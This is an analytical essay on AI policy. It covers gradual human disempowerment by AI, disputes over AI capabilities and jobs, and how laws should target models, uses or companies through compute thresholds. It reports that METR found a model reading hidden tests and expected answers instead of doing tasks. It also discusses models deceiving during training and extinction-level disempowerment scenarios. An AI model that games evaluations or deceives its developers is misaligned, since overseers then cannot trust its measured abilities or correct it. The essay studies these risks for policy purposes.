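Firms pay workers because they need them, and workers spend the money on things they want. In the United States, labor has received around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, the money no longer goes to workers by default, and firms have less reason to make what workers would have bought.

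Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the task and also decide what needs doing. Employers can copy it, run it all night and pay no payroll tax on it. The change may start before AI can do the work. If young people expect a profession to disappear, fewer will train for it, and the resulting shortage will push employers toward AI.

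AI can weaken institutions without anyone plotting or breaking a rule. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival, and a government that does the same fears falling behind other governments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible halfway stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If such teams produce work that reflects human values less well, institutions could begin to drift from those values long before AI works independently.

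The argument also applies to culture. Ideas need people to spread them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and repeat ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that professed love for users. People posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now easily adopt the same persona. Sydney did little harm, but it is an example of culture that spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

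In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over where society goes. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### States that live on resource income

Kulveit and colleagues' closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing wages. If a tenth of its workers emigrate or go on strike, it loses about 8% of its revenue, so it has a reason to keep them content and productive. If wages supply only 10% of revenue and oil the rest, losing the same share of workers costs it about 1%. It can then buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite and ignore nearly everyone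 else. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect as oil revenue.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is rich, and its government spends heavily on its citizens while giving them almost no say. Its situation is closer to the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe than to the extreme one.

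Norway is a harder case for this argument. It has enormous oil income and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before it found the oil. Existing democracies might keep their institutions through an AI boom in the same way. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials, nurses and teachers, and AI might be able to do those jobs, which oil cannot. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would not have to worry about that.

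Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem of lost wages from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed them. Problems can spread from the economy in other ways too. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence law and public attitudes.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
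|---|---|---|
| Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them | Good historical support, but Norway suggests that other things matter too | Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes or labor prove just as responsive as others |
| AI replaces people in most roles, and they do not find new ones | An assumption about the future | Labor keeps its 60% share of income even after AI can do most mental work |
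| Competition forces people to give up control | Plausible, with some examples from business | Firms and countries that keep people in charge do as well as those that do not |
| Each system's drift speeds up the others' | Historical examples of the mechanism, but none of the whole process | Voters use the state to restore their share of income and keep their political rights |

### Do people still own the machines?

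The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen but remains far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that the rest of society could overpower any individual by uniting against them, but rarely does because people do not collude well enough. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude better, especially between America and China. Because people are already copying advanced models cheaply, he expects widespread ownership and "checks and balances forever".

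The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that the argument does not include or require collusion. Each owner hands decisions to an AI because owners who hesitate lose to those who don't. Widespread ownership makes this worse, because it adds competitors and leaves no one able to stop the process. Humans did not have to be in control as a group, because power required the cooperation of many people, who could withdraw it when things got bad enough.

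Mowshowitz is right about collusion. Cowen's point about ownership is more troublesome, and other critics have developed it. If every AI faithfully served its owner, shareholders would still receive the profits and decide how to spend them. They could also ask their AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. Humanity as a whole would lose power only if even the most powerful people failed to keep theirs.

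One reply is that AI will mostly serve companies and ministries, which already constrain the people who nominally run them. Another is that people can recognize a danger and still be unable to avoid it. Every government might know that automating its army is dangerous and still do it because its rivals are. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud draws a parallel with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections, yet saw most of the vast new wealth from the Industrial Revolution go to others. Kings also went from having absolute power to being figureheads.

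The parallel shows that owners can lose their influence without anyone confiscating their property. But they lost it to other people, such as manufacturers and voters, so the parallel is better evidence that today's elites could lose their influence than that humans in general could. Critics have also asked for one concrete story, plausible at every step, that ends with AI in charge rather than a dictator or a group of shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues do not provide one in detail.

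Whether power is passing to identifiable people or to nobody in particular may matter little to most people. Somebody who has lost their job, their bargaining power and any real influence on the government is not much better off because a few billionaires have kept theirs. But the distinction matters a great deal for law, because legislators can tax identifiable people, break up their companies or limit what they may do with an army, and they have no one to target if power is passing to nobody in particular.

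*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a further objection, that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people keep losing influence. A war or a popular revolt could interrupt either trend. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as certain, and they think people can still intervene. But a slower process leaves time for more elections, and people who are losing their livelihoods have a strong reason to vote.

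### Rules that keep people necessary

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may own and tax AI revenue more heavily as it grows. They expect such laws to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind. Mowshowitz shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about human approval, and adds that an employer can replace an overseer who slows things down. An AI barred from owning property could pay a person to hold it on the AI's behalf.

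Governments could at least learn whether the process has begun. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. While voters still have the leverage to insist on it, a legislature could agree in advance to raise taxes or tighten oversight when one of these measures passes a set level.

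The argument that such rules are stopgaps is strongest where competition is fierce, as between armies or trading firms. It is weaker for the institutions that worry Hartzog and Silbey. Juries are slow and amateur by design, and a country doesn't lose wars because its criminal trials are slow. Legislatures could likewise reserve sentencing, some teaching and the drafting of laws for people, and accept the drawbacks. The state would then still need some citizens to do this work, but it would not need most citizens for their taxes or labor.

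## Are AI's capabilities overstated?

Kulveit and Duvenaud's argument depends on AI eventually being able to do most human work. Bender and Hanna doubt that chatbots understand anything. Both sides can find support in the events of 2026, because "overstated" can mean that AI's best work is unimpressive, that AI cannot reliably repeat it, or that AI has changed the economy less than its sellers promised. The first claim is now false, but the other two are much easier to defend.

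### What models can do at their best

In November 2026 AI solved several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to solve for decades. It helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are almost identical, and a computer can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent cannot be calculated as quickly, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026)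 that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

A day later OpenAI released solutions to two problems in optimization. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems. One solution is a new method for linear programming, which businesses use to plan schedules and deliveries.

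Ordinary tests are no longer informative about the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known set of graduate science questions from its index because the best models had nearly mastered them. Experts with doctorates get about 65% of those questions right.

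METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed ceiling. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It indicates how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

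In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and found that the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had shortened to 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, task length increased about 22-fold in roughly a year and a half.

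The trend is better established than the figure of a week. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its previous set and had estimated the rest, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions were used. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be as short as 17 or as long as 92. Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

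Models also cheat on evaluations. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes found ways to read the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of doing the task. It did so more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, so its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

### The plateau that did not come

Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. In a late 2024 interview, *Not on the Best Path*, he told Hoffmann that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". The idea spread in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and the *New Yorker* ran Cal Newport's article "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" AI then got much better, so the plateau claims of 2024 and 2025 were wrong.

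Marcus's view goes back to an experiment he described in 1998. He trained a small neural network to repeat whatever number it received, using only even numbers written in binary. The network could repeat new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so it had never seen a 1 in the last place. He concluded that neural networks are good at filling the gaps between their examples and bad at going beyond them. The strong form of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with a proof that nobody had found before.

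His narrower claim to Hoffmann, that adding more data would not solve the underlying problems, has held up better. Developers went on to add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward when the answer is right. This works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer, but less well for tasks such as choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

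Marcus's other forecasts are also mixed. In the book excerpt *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate*, Marcus (2024) predicted that GPT-5 would arrive late or disappoint, which was fair. He also expected companies to struggle to put such models into extensive daily use, which looks wrong given how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has since grown. The excerpt also lists failed forecasts by optimists, including Elon Musk's promise of a robotaxi fleet in 2020.

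Even people who expect fast progress have underestimated it. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours. By March, she thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A skeptic could fairly answer that her forecast was about one kind of test, and that AI does best on tests.

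### How often models get it right

Artificial Analysis measures what a model does when it lacks an answer. Its original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, and a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

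The rate varies widely among the leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists the lowest rate, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Carbon's 4% is at medium effort, and the firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 11% at high effort.

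A rate of 59% means that a model answers wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, not on 59% of all questions. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 wrongly and declines the other 8. Its rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Another answers only 40 correctly, answers 12 wrongly and declines 48, for a rate of 12 out of 60, or 20%. Both give 12 wrong answers, but the first gives twice as many correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 probably resembles the first model. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

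A model can have a low rate without being very capable. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and evidently declines to answer many questions. Giving correct answers and declining to guess are separate skills, and developers have improved the first without always improving the second. The second may matter more to a lawyer checking a citation or a patient asking about a dose.

Agents that carry out whole tasks have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how unevenly its agents perform on work its researchers give them. The agents finish 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

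In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) used such data to attack forecasts based on METR's chart. He asked how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's answers as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

That is compatible with the 46% figure, since an agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the time on half-hour ones. It may misread a vague request, or lack background that a colleague would have. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, so they leave out much of what makes office work difficult. But some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible, and failing one of those is only weak evidence about an agent's ability. Naam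 has had to answer this objection.

Two other tests are consistent with Naam's figures. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. One was to design a new test for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. So the weakness is real, but it would be rash to base policy on it lasting.

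### Productivity and jobs

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and most of the gain went to the less experienced. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR found the opposite effect among programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They gave 16 programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

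These results are compatible. An assistant that suggests what a good colleague would say greatly helps someone in their first month, but a programmer who has worked on the same code for years has less to learn from it and still has to check its output. Both studies used tools that are now old, and one included only 16 programmers.

Programmers in the METR trial wrongly thought AI had made them 20% faster, which may be the trial's most useful finding. It is a reason to be careful with self-reported time savings such as those in *AI in Science* (September 2026), for which Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% also said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk, so some of the saved time may only add to the ideas waiting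 to be tested in the laboratory.

The largest claimed gain comes from a METR study in November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America notes. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from the published version.

Studies of employment also disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than about 2% on either two years after ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs.

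An average over all workers can hide a fall among beginners, particularly if firms stop hiring but keep their current staff. But Denmark and the United States also had different economies in those years, and American technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The American study controls for changes at each employer, which rules out some other explanations but not all of them.

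National figures show no collapse in employment. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Fortune*, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total layoffs in the country in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend.

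The layoff count relies on employers' own explanations and leaves out firms that don't fill vacancies. Still, an effect large enough to threaten most people's livelihoods would be hard to miss, and it has not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that the agents were not good enough until recently. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

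### Would a weak technology need fewer rules?

If the skeptics were right about everything, companies would be selling a product that doesn't do what the advertisements promise, and hospitals, employers and courts would be relying on it. Governments rarely relax the rules for such a product. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine is effective as well as safe, because a useless medicine harms patients who take it in place of a good one.

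Marcus has long reasoned this way. In the 2024 excerpt, he wrote that AI was not about to kill everyone, and in the same chapter he complained that technology companies play down the need for regulation.

The differences between models' guessing rates strengthen the case for rules on unreliable products. In many American product-liability cases, an injured person must show that the maker could have chosen a reasonable safer design. A developer whose model guesses on 59% of the questions it misses could say that all language models make things up, but the injured person's lawyer could point to a competitor's model that guesses on 4%. The developer would have a decent reply if its own model answered far more questions correctly, but it would need numbers to support it.

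If AI models are weak, that is a reason for lighter rules on harms that only a powerful system could cause. If models could not help anyone make a pathogen, requiring a license to prevent it would waste money. This argument no longer applies to cybersecurity, because current models can already find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

### Does a powerful technology defeat the rules?

Someone who argues the opposite, that regulation will fail because AI is so capable, also has to explain why the law can't keep up, can't detect violations or can't reach the people responsible.

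Speed is one explanation. In 2023 Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, argued that governments should wait for at least some real harm before regulating AI, a remark that Marcus quotes with disapproval. Waiting is sensible when a technology changes slowly, because the eventual rule will fit the problem better. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in two years, which is a short time for a legislature. A law drafted for a model that can write a short program would take effect when models can do months of work. The growth may slow, and a hundredfold increase on tests would mean less in an office. Even so, rapid growth is a reason to legislate earlier and let a regulator update the details, rather than evidence that legislation fails.

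Measurement is a more serious difficulty, because a duty to test for dangerous capabilities only helps if the tests work. METR's previous set of tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, and a model that cheats to get a high score might also find ways to get a low one. An inspector can't enforce a limit on capabilities that nobody can measure. Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer. It would be expensive and would delay some harmless models, but the regulator would not have to build better tests than the companies have.

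Many harms don't depend on high capability. The table separates what a weak system can already do from what happens as AI improves.

| Harm | Can a weak or unreliable system cause it? | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices and fake sexual images | Yes. A fake Joe Biden phoned New Hampshire voters in January 2024 | Fakes get cheaper and harder to spot |
| Wrongful refusals of jobs, loans or benefits | Yes, often because the system is bad | Errors may fall, but unfair criteria can remain |
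| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Yes. The chatbot has to be engaging, and need not be accurate | Probably grows |
| Invented facts in legal or medical work | Yes | Fewer errors, but people check less |
| Large-scale hacking by AI agents | Mostly no | Grows, though defenders improve too |
| Expert help with biological weapons | No | Grows |
| Mass unemployment | Unlikely, though employers may cut jobs too early | Grows, especially with reliability |
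| Loss of human influence over institutions | Only in part, if officials defer to bad systems | Grows |

The first four harms need rules however the debate about superintelligence turns out, and a government that waits for that debate to end will needlessly leave people unprotected. Forecasts of AI's abilities should affect policy most for the last four harms.

Invented facts can do more harm as models improve, because people check the models' work less. Suppose a model invents a fact in 10% of the documents it drafts, and the office using it catches 90% of those errors. Then 1% of documents go out with an error. A better model invents a fact in only 2% of documents, but the staff have learned to trust it and now catch only 20% of the errors, so 1.6% of documents go out with an error. The better model would satisfy a rule that only requires developers to lower their error rates, so the office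 needs its own duty to keep checking.

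## Can rules fix on a technology with no set purpose?

Lawmakers have to choose between regulating how people use AI, such as by requiring an office to keep checking its documents, and regulating the model itself, such as by requiring its developer to lower the error rate. The choice is harder for general-purpose AI than for most products, because product-safety law usually starts from what a product is for.

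### Safe for what?

An inspector can test a ladder because everyone knows what people do with ladders. To sell a medical device in the United States, a company has to state the device's intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence against that statement. Product law also covers uses that the maker didn't intend but should have expected, so a maker of kitchen chairs has to allow for people standing on them.

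The developer of a language model can expect people to ask the model for a diagnosis, a contract, a bedtime story and thousands of other things. The developer can state in the terms of service that the model is not a doctor, but people will still describe their symptoms to it. The developer can foresee almost every use in a general way, but rarely in enough detail to test it.

Wang and colleagues explain how the lack of a set purpose affects testing. To check a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, an evaluator runs it on past loans that the developer kept out of the training data and counts the correct predictions. The evaluator knows what to measure, the loans resemble those the bank will see, and another evaluator can repeat the test. For a general-purpose model, evaluators have to invent scenarios, often multiple-choice questions, meant to reveal a broad ability such as reasoning.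 Scores on these tests are a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job.

The uses of a general-purpose model don't share one danger that a rule could address. A children's story may be unsuitable for its readers' age, a legal draft may expose a client's secrets, and a piece of software may contain security holes. A rule that covers all these uses can't address the particular risks of each. According to Wang and colleagues, regulators can then target only technical properties such as the model's size, and they write rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

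### The model, the use or the company

Wang and colleagues would aim rules at the uses of AI, their effects and the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice, phones his mother and persuades her to transfer her savings. The chain involves the developer of the voice-cloning model, the app that sold the cloned voice, the telephone company and the bank. A rule that made the bank hold unusually large transfers for a day might prevent more fraud than any rule about the model, and it would also work against a criminal who imitated the voice without AI.

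In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models, because far more people have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that made decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include minor steps leading up to one. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

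Rules on uses also come too late to prevent some dangers. If a model learns to deceive people during training, a hospital or bank that later uses it has little chance of noticing and may itself be deceived. To write such rules, lawmakers would also have to predict how people will use systems that don't exist yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to rules on models. A developer may combine dozens of small models into one system that is more dangerous than any one of them. It may also fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of a model. The word "model" is itself hard to apply because developers keep adjusting old models and connecting them to new software, so a law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new".

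They would regulate the company instead of the model, so nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. It could require the company to report regularly whether it has found dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running.

They compare this with the way American law treats banks and medicines. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because what a company does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't usually make the pill more dangerous. A bank can make a safe account risky overnight by managing its money badly, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer is more like the bank, since it keeps changing its product and can weaken the safeguards at any time.

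| Target | Example of a rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Test every model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Dangers that arise in training, whoever uses the model later | Capable models that took less computation; poor security at the developer |
| The use | Assess any AI system that helps decide who gets a job | Known harms at employers, banks and hospitals | Criminals, accidents before release and uses nobody foresaw |
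| The company | Make the biggest spenders report dangerous abilities | Testing, security and internal use, whatever the model's size | Small developers, many foreign ones, and anyone running a published model |

The two papers conflict less than their recommendations suggest, because they address different harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the most advanced systems and leave out narrow tools, such as those that process insurance claims. A rule on companies would have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but it would do little for a job applicant wrongly rejected by a cheap hiring tool. A government that wants to prevent both harms needs both kinds of rule.

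Companies might split themselves up to stay below a spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to developers well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer to it. (Ball went on to work for the White House and is now at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.)

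### What counts as training computation

The laws on frontier models mostly begin with the model. They set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. This computation is measured in additions and multiplications, and a common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

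Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶, as did SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

The two laws also count computation differently. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's AI Act counts computation that developers use to improve a model before deployment, and its preamble explicitly includes generating synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes. California's list doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer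 uses 7 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 4 × 10²⁴ for generating synthetic data, the EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold, but the model would be under it if the synthetic data didn't count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other puzzles. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier point, and the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model goes on learning after release, all the computation it ever uses might count as training. A developer might use a very large model to discover a more efficient method, then use that method to train a small model that is just as capable. Lawyers could answer each of these questions, but states may answer them differently, and a company close to the threshold has reason to prefer whichever answer exempts it.

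Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. This omission has mattered more since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before replying and usually does better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

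### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. After two years it will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well under both thresholds.

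So cutting a threshold to a tenth makes up for only 15 months of progress, or 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year. Progress may also have sped up since the estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text, and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Both larger training runs and better methods can cause that, so the finding doesn't give a new figure for efficiency.

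This might not matter if the law is only meant to cover the best models of the day. Developers usually use what they save to train better models, so the frontier could stay above the threshold while models with older levels of ability fall below it. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which put them below California's threshold. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took.

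That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

### Which models the laws still cover

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under California's law, however capable it is. Its developer may still have duties because of another model it has trained. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

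Suppose a company with $40 billion in revenue trains one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and five others with 6 × 10²⁵ each. Under California's law, the largest model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it has to publish a safety framework. But for the other five, it doesn't have to publish the report required with each new frontier model or report critical incidents. If it trains only the five smaller models, the law doesn't apply to it at all.

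IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10²⁶-FLOP threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

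The European threshold is holding up better. A model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations is at six times the threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, because the EU only presumes risk from the amount of computation, whereas California makes computation part of the definition of the models it covers.

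A spending trigger would easily have covered Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for answering customers' questions and wouldn't count as research. Even so, the company's spending grew sharply while most of its models stayed under 10²⁶, which is good evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that companies are easier to track than models.

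### Lowering the threshold

David Sacks, the investor who argues that liability is enough, objects to a federal bill that sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

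Kaplan's figures suggest that 10²⁷ operations is too high a threshold to cover most of Anthropic's models, but Sacks is right that training with 10²⁵ is cheap. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while 10²⁶ operations would cost $140 million. These estimates are roughly consistent with what Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025). The company said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

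A law can spare start-ups by adding a condition about the company. California already does this with revenue, and developers who meet only the compute threshold have to provide just a high-level transparency report, according to an official California Assembly analysis. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold and instead covers anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

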